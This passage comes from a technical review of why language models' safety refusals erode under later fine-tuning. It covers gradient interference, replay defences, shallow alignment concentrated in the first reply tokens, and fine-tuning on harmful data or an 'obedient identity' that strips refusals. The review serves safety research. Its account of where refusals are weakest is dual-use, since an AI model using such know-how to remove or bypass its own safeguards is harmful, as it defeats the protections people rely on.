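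Width under random noise fails the first test. In the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues found safety basins as wide as those for general knowledge. But when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models, refusals collapsed in both while general knowledge declined much less. Width along the path of fine-tuning does better, as the overlap score and *AsFT* show, but researchers can measure it only after running the fine-tuning. The geometry therefore describes how changes to the weights cause damage, but doesn't explain why harmless data push the weights in a damaging direction. Interference between the gradients of different tasks is one possible explanation.

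Pretraining may lead to a wide basin for two reasons. Gradient steps are noisy because each uses only a small batch, and theoretical work suggests that this noise drives training toward flatter regions. Abilities learned early also have to survive all later updates, which would favor solutions that tolerate changes to the weights. Chen and colleagues saw the basin widen gradually during pretraining in a 127-million-parameter model. The overtraining study found the opposite trend in other small models, so more pretraining does not reliably widen the basin.

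However, developers can widen a basin on purpose. Chen and colleagues pretrained models of the same small size while adding random noise to the weights at every step. These models withstood noise better and lost less of their earlier ability when fine-tuned on Alpaca. Because this result is experimental and not just a correlation, it supports the claim that flatness helps preserve pretrained abilities. It doesn't establish that ordinary pretraining produces enough flatness to explain the difference in durability between pretraining and post-training.

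The closest equivalent for refusals is a fine-tuning method that seeks flat regions of the loss. Guo and colleagues tried it on the same 100 Alpaca examples, and it reduced unsafe answers from 63.6% to 32.7% in the original Qwen chat model but only from 75.4% to 63.3% in Llama. With 5,000 examples, the benefit shrank or disappeared in most of the models.

Sharpness also depends on how a network represents a function. For example, a model might output the product ab of two weights, with a target of 1 and a loss of ½(ab − 1)². The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same output, but the largest curvature, a² + b², is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. Similarly, in standard transformer attention, multiplying the query weights by 10 and dividing the key weights by 10 leaves every attention score unchanged. A raw eigenvalue therefore can't show that one model's safety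 is more fragile than another's. Measuring how much an actual update changes the outputs avoids this problem, and ½ΔᵀFΔ approximates that change for small updates. Comparing two behaviors in the same weights is also more reliable than comparing different models, though rescaling can still affect the comparison if the behaviors rely on different weights.

None of these four papers compares widths for the same behavior learned at different stages. MMLU and AdvBench differ in subject, difficulty and scoring as well as in when the model learned the material. Researchers could use the fair test of durability here too, teaching the same material early to one model and late to another. They would need to train both models to the same score and measure width along random and fine-tuning directions.

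Guo and colleagues provide a partial comparison in the other direction, between two things learned late. Training Qwen2.5-7B on a news-knowledge task raised its score from 32.1 to 39.4, and it still scored 37.9 after further training on 100 Alpaca examples. The same 100 examples raised safety-trained Qwen's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to around 70%. Qwen therefore kept about four-fifths of its gain in news knowledge but lost most of its refusals. Since it learned both late, the stage of training can't explain the difference. The Llama results are weaker support, since its news score rose only from 44.6 to 46.2 and then fell to 39.8.

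## Catastrophic forgetting and what later data rehearse

Qwen learned its news knowledge and its refusals equally late, so the data that followed may explain why one survived better than the other. On this account, new training damages earlier learning it conflicts with and maintains earlier learning it happens to exercise.

### How new learning damages old learning

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic interference, in which a neural network that learns one set of material and then another can lose much of the first. Researchers have since found the same problem in image classifiers, reinforcement learning agents and language models.

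A single gradient step shows how it happens. Let g_old be the gradient of the loss on the old material and g_new the gradient on the new data. A step on the new data moves the weights by −η g_new, so the old loss changes by about

ΔL_old ≈ −η g_old · g_new

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their inner product is positive and the step improves performance on the old material. If they point in opposing directions, the step worsens that performance, which is called interference. If they are perpendicular, the step affects performance on the old material only through the curvature term from the geometric account.

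In a model's final layer, the inner product splits into two factors. This layer multiplies an internal state h by a matrix to get a score for each possible next token. For one old and one new example,

g_old · g_new = (h_old · h_new)(e_old · e_new)

where e is the error, the model's probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the right token and 0 for the rest). Two examples therefore affect each other only if their internal states overlap, and if the overlap is positive, they interfere when they require opposite changes in the output.

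Suppose a model can open its reply with either a refusal or an answer, and it assigns 90% probability to refusing a harmful request and 90% to answering a harmless one. The errors, measured as predicted probability minus target for refusal and answer in that order, are (−0.1, 0.1) on the harmful request and (0.1, −0.1) on the harmless one. Their dot product is −0.02. If the model's internal states for the two requests overlap, each training step on the harmless request makes the model slightly less likely to refuse the harmful one, even though the harmless example has nothing to do with safety.

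Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2017 called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It adds a penalty to the new loss,

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θ* stands for the weights after the old task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ is the diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix for weight i. Weights that strongly affect the old behavior become expensive to move. The method needs no old data during the new training, but it treats each weight separately, so it can miss damage that comes from many weights moving together.

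Replay mixes old examples into the new data. Robins brought the idea from human psychology to neural networks in the 1990s under the name rehearsal, according to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Learning* (2023). If old examples make up a share r of each batch, the old loss changes by about

ΔL_old ≈ −η [ (1 − r) g_old · g_new + r ‖g_old‖² ]

The second term always lowers the old loss, and it usually grows as performance on the old material gets worse, because larger errors produce larger gradients. Forgetting stops once the two terms balance, so a small share of old data can be enough to limit it.

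The model can even generate the old data itself. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small model on English and Spanish and then fine-tuned it on Spanish alone. Penalizing changes in its predictions on text it had generated earlier nearly eliminated forgetting, even at high learning rates. The penalty didn't work for a model that had been pretrained longer and was close to its capacity, which had to lose some of its old knowledge to learn anything new.

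### Why the oldest learning does not go first

Harmon and colleagues found that ordinary post-training caused mostly low to moderate forgetting of pretrained knowledge. This is less than we would expect if new training overwrote earlier learning whatever its content, because pretraining comes before every other stage and should then suffer most.

The usual explanation is that later training gives a model more practice in what it learned from pretraining than in what it learned from post-training. Fine-tuning on a company's customer emails, for example, exercises spelling, grammar, common facts and text prediction, but the emails contain hardly any dangerous requests to refuse and few occasions to show a particular character.

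A model with two weights shows the effect. Both weights start at 1, and the later data have the loss

(w₁ − 1)² + 0.5 w₂²

so they favor a value of 1 for the first weight and pull weakly toward 0 on the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight has no gradient and stays at 1. The second shrinks by a tenth at each step, and after 20 steps it is at 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. Neither weight had more training than the other. Rehearsal also repairs damage: if something knocked the first weight down to 0.5, another 20 steps would bring it back to about 0.994.

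But the second weight falls because the later data push it down, not because they fail to rehearse it. Without the term 0.5 w₂², it would stay at 1. The explanation therefore needs evidence both that later data rehearse pretrained abilities and that training on ordinary data actively weakens refusals.

### Evidence that later data rehearse pretraining

There is little direct evidence for implicit rehearsal. In the closest test, Palit, Draye and colleagues (*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, 2026) trained a small transformer on the biographies of two groups of invented people. For each attribute, such as hometown or employer, group A's answers came from one half of a list and group B's from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people without replaying the original biographies. When the new people's answers came from B's half of the list, recall of B stayed mostly intact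 while recall of A collapsed. When the answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly.

Overlap with the later data therefore protected group B from the collapse, even though the new biographies shared only answer words with the old ones and never repeated a fact about anyone in group B. In a simplified version of the model, however, the overlap also caused the old facts to be lost slowly, because new facts competed with them for the same answers.

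The same study found a hint of rehearsal in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with a billion parameters. During fine-tuning on documents that stated new facts and repeated none of the old ones, the model's recall of old facts rose slightly but soon fell. The researchers attribute the initial gain to the model becoming more likely to continue a prompt with an answer rather than other text.

Deliberate replay has a much larger effect. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a language model learned six sets of facts in sequence. Without replay, it kept 19.3% of its recall of the first set after the five later updates. It kept 84.8% when half of the material for each update came from earlier sets. This shows that a model can also quickly forget facts that it learns late and doesn't practice. But a dataset of customer emails would probably rehearse earlier material much less than this replay did.

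Harmon and colleagues' findings also fit implicit rehearsal. Performance in mathematics improved during post-training while cultural knowledge declined most, as one would expect if post-training data give more practice in mathematics than in cultural facts.

Rehearsal has a harder time explaining why rare facts survive. Few fine-tuning sets mention a given minor politician's birthplace, yet models retain most such facts. They may survive because nothing interferes with them. A question about an obscure person has little in common with most new examples, so the inner product of its gradient with theirs should be close to zero. Rehearsal more plausibly explains why grammar and general reasoning survive, since almost any text exercises them.

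Researchers could test whether implicit rehearsal matters by training two copies of a model on later datasets that differ only in whether they include, for example, arithmetic. If it matters, arithmetic performance should decline more in the copy trained without arithmetic data.

### Evidence that ordinary data push against refusals

The evidence for interference with refusals is stronger. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated safety training as the first task in a sequence and a customer's fine-tuning as the second. They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals and half harmless requests that sounded harmful. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the model on mathematics problems, the sentiment of film reviews, or programming.

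They compared ordinary fine-tuning with six continual-learning methods, including these four:

- EWC penalizes changes to weights that matter for safety.
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalizes changes in the model's last internal states on the customer's own data, and uses no safety examples.
- A-GEM stores some safety examples and computes their gradient at each step. If the new gradient conflicts with it, the method removes the conflicting part.
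- Dark Experience Replay (DER) also stores safety examples, and penalizes departures from the scores that the safe model gave to each token on them.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered, averaged over three test sets, and the model's accuracy on mathematics:

| Method | Harmful answers after mathematics | After sentiment | After programming | Accuracy on mathematics |
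|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |

A-GEM gives the most direct test of interference. When g_new · g_safe is negative, it replaces the new gradient with

g_new − (g_new · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

which is perpendicular to the safety gradient. The model therefore gets no extra practice in refusing. It only avoids the part of each step that would, to first order, increase its loss on the stored refusals. Removing that part cut harmful answers after mathematics training from 66.0% to 0.9%, at a cost of about two points of accuracy. Harmless mathematics problems must therefore produce gradients that conflict with refusals, and this conflict accounts for most of the damage.

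In the LwF experiment, keeping the model's internal states stable while it learned mathematics preserved most of its safety, even though none of the training examples involved a refusal. A lack of rehearsal is therefore not enough to explain the loss of safety.

Interference becomes stronger when the data contain openly harmful answers. With 10% harmful examples, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose to between 6.8% and 16.6% under A-GEM, depending on the task, while DER kept it below 6%. With 20%, the model trained with LwF answered 55.6% of harmful requests. DER needed few stored refusals to keep the rate low. In the mathematics run with 10% harmful examples, it held the rate to 3.5% with 50 stored refusals, compared with 2.3% with 250.

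These models had much less post-training than a commercial assistant, and their safety training came in a single block. Both differences may have made them easier to damage and easier to protect.

Penalties on changes to individual weights, such as EWC, are less reliable than replay. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models successively on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. EWC cut the average rate of harmful answers from 36.7% to 17.4% in Qwen2.5, but only from 44.2% to 40.2% in Llama 3.1. On HarmBench, a broader test that includes jailbreaks, Llama did slightly worse with EWC (31.0%) than without it (27.8%).

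### Preserving refusals or teaching more of them

Replayed refusals are also new safety training, so a model that still refuses harmful requests after replay may have relearned the behavior rather than kept it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated these two effects. They mixed 500 stored examples into the 5,000 for each task: 350 harmful requests with refusals, and 150 harmless requests, worded like harmful ones, with helpful answers.

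In one condition, the model trained directly on the stored responses. In another, it learned to reproduce the token scores that the original chat model gave on those responses, a method called distillation. A third condition combined the two. The table gives averages over three of the six task orders, and its harmless requests come from a test designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
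|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Three tasks, no replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With stored responses | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on the stored responses made Mistral refuse far more often than it ever had. Because this behavior was new, it is weak evidence about forgetting. Distillation tests preservation better, and it kept both models close to their original behavior, including the faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three-quarters of the harmless ones.

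In the run without replay, training on the three harmless tasks made Llama more willing to answer harmful requests, and its refusals of harmless requests fell even more steeply, from 72.4% to 11.1%. The tasks seem to have made the model more willing to answer almost any request. This fits the final-layer example above, where training the model to answer one request weakens its refusal of another.

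### Task order and task similarity

How much a task weakens refusals can vary with the tasks that came before it, because the inner product depends on the current weights. Science questions raised Llama's rate of harmful answers by 4.6 points when they were the first task and by 12.9 or 21.7 points when they were the last.

Programming, by contrast, narrowed the range of rates across task orders. Across all six orders, Llama answered between 5.8% and 38.8% of harmful requests before this task and between 19.6% and 30.4% after it. Mistral answered between 52.1% and 75.8% before and between 57.9% and 67.1% after. When programming came last, it lowered the rate in both models, even though the data contained no refusals.

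This looks more like the two-weight model, in which the data pull each weight toward a target, than like steady erosion. It also means harmless data can restore some refusals as well as remove them. Science questions fit this pattern less well, since Llama's rate afterwards depended heavily on how many tasks had come before.

Similarity between tasks should also matter, but the evidence is mixed. Bach and colleagues found that the most damaging harmless examples were mostly short-answer questions. But in experiments by Alssum and colleagues, sentiment classification, which requires equally short answers, did the least damage. The prompts may explain the difference. Thousands of film-review prompts in a fixed format probably produce internal states unlike those produced by most harmful requests, so a model could learn to label the reviews without changing much else. The short questions in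 the Bach study came from a varied collection of ordinary instructions, which may overlap more with harmful requests. Neither study tested this explanation.

Pretrained skills can suffer from interference too. When Bach and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical multiple-choice questions, its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 32.5 points. Training only on the examples with moderate gradients reduced the drop to 2.5 points. Mathematics is a broad skill that models begin learning well before the end of post-training, but multiple-choice answers give no practice in writing out a calculation. Bach and colleagues also found that limiting the size of every gradient barely protected refusals in Qwen2.5. This suggests that the content of the examples matters more than the occasional large step.

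### Lost access and lost knowledge

A model may retain what it learned even when its score falls. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan found in 2023 that a different prompt could bring back abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. Zheng, Cai and colleagues tested this with invented facts in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025).

Researchers trained a model on statements about 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about them, and finally trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of that last stage, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. At various points during the stage, the researchers retrained a copy of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The copy taken after 150 steps scored close to 100%, and the one taken at the end scored 96%. Retraining on one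 person's hometown can't teach a model another person's, so the model must have kept the facts but lost the ability to produce them when asked.

Replay also prevented much of the loss. When the training data included 20% of the old questions, final accuracy on the original people was 76.9%, compared with 11.2% without replay and at best 13.5% with EWC. Freezing the model's lowest layers raised accuracy to 44.2% without any old data.

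Zheng and colleagues saw a similar reversal with safety. Training Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten examples of a new, fully obedient identity cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the earlier safety training had survived, because the test contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. A fair control would train a base model on the same ten refusals and also test both models on harmless requests. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes such reversals to training that affects only the first few tokens of a reply.

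Palit and colleagues offer a more detailed mechanism. The internal states for different questions share a common part, because the questions have a similar form. Let α be the size of that overlap, and δ̄_new the average gradient of the new facts' loss with respect to their own internal states. Early in training, the internal state for every old fact then changes at the rate

dh_old/dt ≈ −α δ̄_new

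Since this rate is the same for all the old facts, their states move together. The shift favors the new answers and hides the old ones, but it mostly preserves the differences among the old facts. In the small transformer, recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, then partly returned as training on the new facts continued. Recall then eroded more slowly as the states of individual facts drifted apart. Subtracting the common shift from the model's token scores removed the collapse but not the slow erosion.

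The recovery depends on normalization, a standard step in transformers that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. A large shared shift leaves less of that length for the information that identifies each fact. Later training to distinguish the new facts shrinks the shift, which makes the old facts accessible again.

In OLMo 2 1B, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were randomly assigned details about invented people. It didn't recover when the new facts were about real products and their makers. A product's type helps predict its maker, so the common shift remained useful for predicting the new answers. In both cases, removing the strongest single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did not.

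Palit and colleagues did not test refusals, but harmless fine-tuning may meet the same conditions. Chat prompts share a format, and nearly every reply in an ordinary dataset answers the request. A shift toward answering shared across prompts would make refusals fail together, before the model had learned much about the new task. Because that shift would help with every new example, further training on the same data would not push the model to reverse it, as with the real products. One could test this by removing the strongest direction from each update and counting how many refusals return.

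If refusals fail in this way, the difference between how well refusals and pretrained facts survive is smaller than the test scores suggest. But the score is still what matters for safety, because a model that could refuse a request but answers it anyway is just as dangerous as one that never learned to refuse. Both count as a loss under the definition of durability used here.

### Why choosing harmless data is not enough

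Under the interference formula, even harmless new data can damage refusals if the gradients conflict. Removing the examples that conflict with refusals may not prevent this, because refusals still collapsed when Guo and colleagues trained only on the least conflicting Alpaca examples.

A likely reason is that the gradients change as the weights move. An example that is harmless at the first step may conflict with refusals at the tenth. A-GEM recalculates the conflict at each step, and it prevented nearly all the damage from harmless data. Zheng and colleagues tried blocking a fixed direction, the average path along which ten trial runs had lost the old task. Accuracy on the old task reached only 13.3%, and the ten paths had an average cosine similarity of 0.4. Guo and Zheng used different models and tasks, but in both experiments a check made only before training missed most of the damage.

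Interference may also explain why some behavior learned late in training lasts. A backdoor responds to a trigger that ordinary prompts don't contain, so the internal states the trigger produces may overlap little with those produced by later data. Refusals have no such trigger, and a request for malware is worded much like a request for any other program. Malware was among the categories in which refusals weakened consistently when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data.

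## Narrow and shallow changes

The fifth explanation is that post-training changes the model too little. A base model has trained on many refusals, apologies and helpful answers, and it can produce any of them. Post-training mostly changes which of these the model produces, in a limited range of contexts and largely through the first few words of a reply. Later training then only has to reverse that change. This explanation doesn't depend on post-training being short, because a long run in which every example teaches the same opening phrase would still make a narrow change.

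### The first few words of a refusal

Qi, Panda and colleagues gave the best-known version of this idea, which they call shallow safety alignment, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They first observed that a model's refusals usually begin with the same few words. Their test set was HEx-PHI, 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study, also led by Qi, that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma chat model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

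They then gave the same requests to the base models, with and without the first words of a reply. Without them, the base version of Llama-2 answered harmfully 68.6% of the time and the base version of Gemma 85.4%. When the reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. So a base model can already continue a refusal that has been started for it. The same opening would presumably make it refuse harmless requests too, so the test doesn't show that a base model can tell which requests to refuse.

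This gives safety training an easy shortcut. For a harmful answer with tokens h₁, h₂, … to a request x,

π(h|x) = π(h₁|x) × π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

and lowering the first factor is enough to bring the whole product close to zero. To find out whether chat models had taken the shortcut, the researchers ran chat and base models over the same harmful answers and computed the KL divergence between them at each position. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. When they started Llama-2's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model went on to answer harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time.

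Standard training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example responses don't switch from a harmful answer to a refusal halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, it almost never trains on one that starts badly.

### Why a shallow change is easy to undo

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. The loss and gradients were largest on the first few tokens of each answer, where the model's outputs also changed most.

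The final-layer formula from the previous section explains the pattern. Training raises a target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If safety training has reduced the probability of an opening token in a harmful answer to 0.1%, then 1 − p is 0.999, close to its maximum. Safety training barely changed the predictions for later tokens, so the chat model predicts them about as well as the base model does, and training on them produces only small updates.

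Harmless data can produce large early gradients for a different reason. Chat models learn to open helpful replies with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the replies in many datasets start with the answer. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on dialogue summaries, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps and reached 25.5% after more than 600. On database queries, the corresponding rates were 13.6% and 14.9%. Between 86% and 90% of the increase therefore came in the first ten steps. They suggest that changing how the model opens ordinary replies also disturbs how it opens refusals.

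One of their control experiments supports this and also weakens the case that harmless fine-tuning has to do damage. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps (warmup, a common practice) cut harmful answers after fine-tuning on the dialogue summaries from 23.4% to 3.8%, with no loss of quality on the task. Warmup made no difference when the data were harmful. Bach and colleagues found that limiting the size of gradients barely protected Qwen2.5. The two results can be compatible because Adam rescales gradients before applying them, so a cap on gradients can leave the steps almost as large as before, while warmup shrinks the steps themselves.

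### Deeper training and protected openings

If shallowness causes fragility, deeper safety training should last longer. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the model learned to refuse from the start, and otherwise its reply already contained 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and it learned to break off and refuse. They also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier replies, which kept the rest of its behavior stable.

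After this training, the model produced harmful output only 4.5% of the time when given 40 tokens of a harmful answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the original and deepened models on the same data. The table gives the share of harmful answers afterwards.

| Later fine-tuning data | Original | Deepened | Original, with warmup | Deepened, with warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 89.4% | 51.5% |
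| A fully obedient identity | 79.5% | 53.9% | 44.8% | 37.0% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

The deepened model did better in every row. It kept nearly all its refusals after training on harmless data, but training on harmful examples still removed more than half of them. It had also received more safety training than the original, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same amount of ordinary refusals. Without that control, the whole gain can't be credited to depth, even though extra safety training doesn't reliably help on its own. Guo and colleagues found that 256 additional safety examples left Llama 3.1 no better protected against Alpaca.

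A second experiment left the model shallow and protected its opening words during fine-tuning. The new objective multiplies the gradient at each position t by

wₜ = 2σ( βₜ [ log π_aligned(yₜ) − log π_θ(yₜ) ] )

with both probabilities conditional on the text so far. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model in training gives the target token more probability than the original chat model did. Suppose that probability has grown by a factor of e, about 2.7. With β = 2, the weight is down to 0.24, and with β = 0.1 it is still 0.95. Qi and colleagues used values of 0.5 and 2 for the first five tokens and 0.1 for the rest.

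With this constraint, harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers to 4.6% instead of 88.9%. Using 0.1 at every position gave almost no protection (86.2%). Using 2 at every position protected the model fully but left it unable to learn, and its accuracy on mathematics was 2.1% instead of 41.7%. The location of the constraint therefore matters, and most of the effect comes from five tokens. Warmup also helped, since the constrained model's rate of harmful answers reached 29.1% without it. The method is useful for a company that runs a fine-tuning service, but anyone with their own copy of the model can train without the constraint.

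These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and later work indicates that depth varies with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents training data in stages, measuring how strongly each method suppressed each token in 200 unsafe responses. The staged version suppressed the tokens at positions 20 to 100 by 9.0 on average, against 3.3 for standard DPO, and its total suppression was about three times as large. According to the paper, this depth makes the model more resistant to replies that begin with harmful text. Such resistance is different from durability under further training, although the two improved together in Llama-2.

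A model whose refusal behavior is shallow can also keep complying with a harmful request while its internal state holds the information it needs to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers, and examined the model's internal state at those tokens. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly that state separated harmful content from harmless. The separation was much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer.

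### A wrapper over intact abilities

While token positions show where a change appears in the output, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for where it occurs inside the network in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They pretrained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a given letter occurs. In the main experiment, the model was pretrained to count a's or c's, and only very rarely b's. It was then fine-tuned to count b's on strings that always contained exactly one more b than a.

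A model can solve that task by counting a and adding one, without learning to count b. The fine-tuned model appeared from its answers to have lost the ability to count a. But when Jain and colleagues removed the 5 to 15 neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task, the model again gave the count of a and did worse on the new task. They could also still recover the count of a from the model's intermediate layers with a linear classifier. They call the small component added by fine-tuning a wrapper. In their account, fine-tuning left the old ability in place and changed what the model did with its result.

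They also retrained the model to count a after 10,000 iterations of fine-tuning. It relearned this within 100 to 1,000 iterations if b had been common in its pretraining, and in about 3,000 if b had been rare. A comparison model that had only ever learned to count b needed 4,500 iterations and a larger learning rate to learn to count a. The gap is therefore fairly modest in the rare-b case, where the wrapper was clearest.

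A version with simple English stories gave similar results. The researchers taught models to write stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. One of these models still wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same rate as a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. Thirty iterations of training on twists brought the first model to 56% and the second to 31%. After 3,000 iterations, the rates were 75% and 81%. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each came from about 16 stories, so the exact values mean little. The faster early gain appeared with every fine-tuning method they tried.

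The wrapper finding is limited evidence about refusals for two reasons. First, the revival experiments trained models directly on the suppressed behavior, which is closer to adversarial fine-tuning than to fine-tuning on a customer's harmless data. Second, the old abilities survived best under small learning rates. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, and at the higher of these two rates some of the underlying computation began to change.

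### Tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis

The broadest form of the idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which comes from *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. *LIMA* tested this with 1,000 varied prompts, paired with responses in one consistent style.

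*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) calls the hypothesis that post-training only selects a format "at best, an over-simplification". If the hypothesis were right, models would stop improving after a few examples. Across Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models, performance on reasoning tasks instead kept rising with the number of examples, following a power law. Post-trained models could also learn to use new facts in questions that take several steps. Formatting and style level off after as few as 100 examples, according to a summary of the paper's results in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026). Similarly, in the 2026 paper's own experiments on a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, a minimal amount of supervised fine-tuning set the form of the answers, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

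*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separated the two components more directly by isolating the part of an aligned model's behavior that it classes as superficial and adding only that part to the base model. This was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but the combined model still did worse than the aligned one on grade-school mathematics and TruthfulQA. The hypothesis therefore fits refusals much better than the rest of what post-training teaches.

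If so, durability should vary within post-training, with refusals failing early and reasoning skills lasting longer. The comparison by Guo and colleagues is consistent with this, since Qwen kept most of the news knowledge it had learned late under the same fine-tuning that removed most of its refusals. But the comparison used a single task in one model, and it tested factual knowledge rather than reasoning.

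Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make "superficial" measurable. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of at least δ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The program can contain training examples, a small set of new weights or a prompt, all in compressed form, so its size can be used to compare every way of adapting a model. No one can compute the minimum size, but any program that works gives an upper bound. The researchers tested models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and following instructions. On some of these tasks, 151 kilobytes, the size of one ordinary image, was enough for strong results.

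The same measurements show that post-training can contribute a lot. Adapting a pretrained model until its performance stopped improving typically took a program of megabytes to gigabytes, while a post-trained model reached the same performance with a program several orders of magnitude shorter. Most of the ability was therefore present after pretraining, but post-training made it far easier to access.

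A short program is at best indirect evidence about durability. It shows how little information can switch a behavior on, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured neither refusals nor resistance to later training. Switching off a pretrained ability may take just as little information. "Give a wrong answer to every sum" is a short instruction, and a model could probably learn it from a few examples. So the argument from information doesn't explain why training on harmless data weakens refusals but not arithmetic.

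### Rebound and driving forces

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang et al., May 2026) uses a formula to connect narrow answers to fragility. The alignment score S is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, averaged over prompts. For safety, an answer counts as aligned if a judge model labels it safe. A training step changes the probability of each token, and the paper works out how much each change moves S.

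At a given point in a reply, the effect is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the chance that the finished reply will be aligned. If q is 0.9 before the first word, this factor is 0.09. If the reply then opens with "I cannot" and q rises to 0.999, the factor falls to 0.001. Changes to the opening therefore matter most when the opening settles the outcome, as it does in a shallow model. (The paper gives a different reason, that early prefixes are individually more probable. But later positions have correspondingly more possible prefixes, and their probabilities always sum to 1.)

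As the section on elasticity described, the change in S under supervised fine-tuning splits into a rebound force R, set by the model's current distribution, and a driving force D, set by the new data. Both depend on a kernel, a table of how much training on one token in one context affects the score of another token elsewhere. In the simplest case, the identity kernel, each token affects only itself, and for a one-token answer the rebound force is

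R = (1 − S) N₋ − S N₊

where N₊ and N₋ again measure how narrow the aligned and unaligned answers are, from 1 for a single answer down to 0.1 for ten equally likely ones.

Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time and spreads its unaligned answers evenly over ten tokens. If all its aligned answers use the same token,

R = 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.89

If they too are spread over ten tokens,

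R = 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.08

The narrow model has the same score, but the force on it is 11 times as strong, because training that promotes some other token lowers each existing token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. If a single refusal token has 90% of the probability, its logit drops by 0.9 units and each unaligned token's by 0.01, a difference of 0.89. If ten refusal tokens have 9% each, their logits drop by only 0.09, a difference of 0.08.

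The two forces are the two halves of the gradient of supervised fine-tuning, which is the difference between the model's probabilities and those in the data. The "rebound force" therefore doesn't move the model by itself, despite its name. If the new data match what the model would say anyway, D is +0.89 in the first case and cancels R exactly. The model moves only when the data differ from what it would already say. This is also true in the classical theory of forgetting, to which the decomposition adds the dependence on narrowness.

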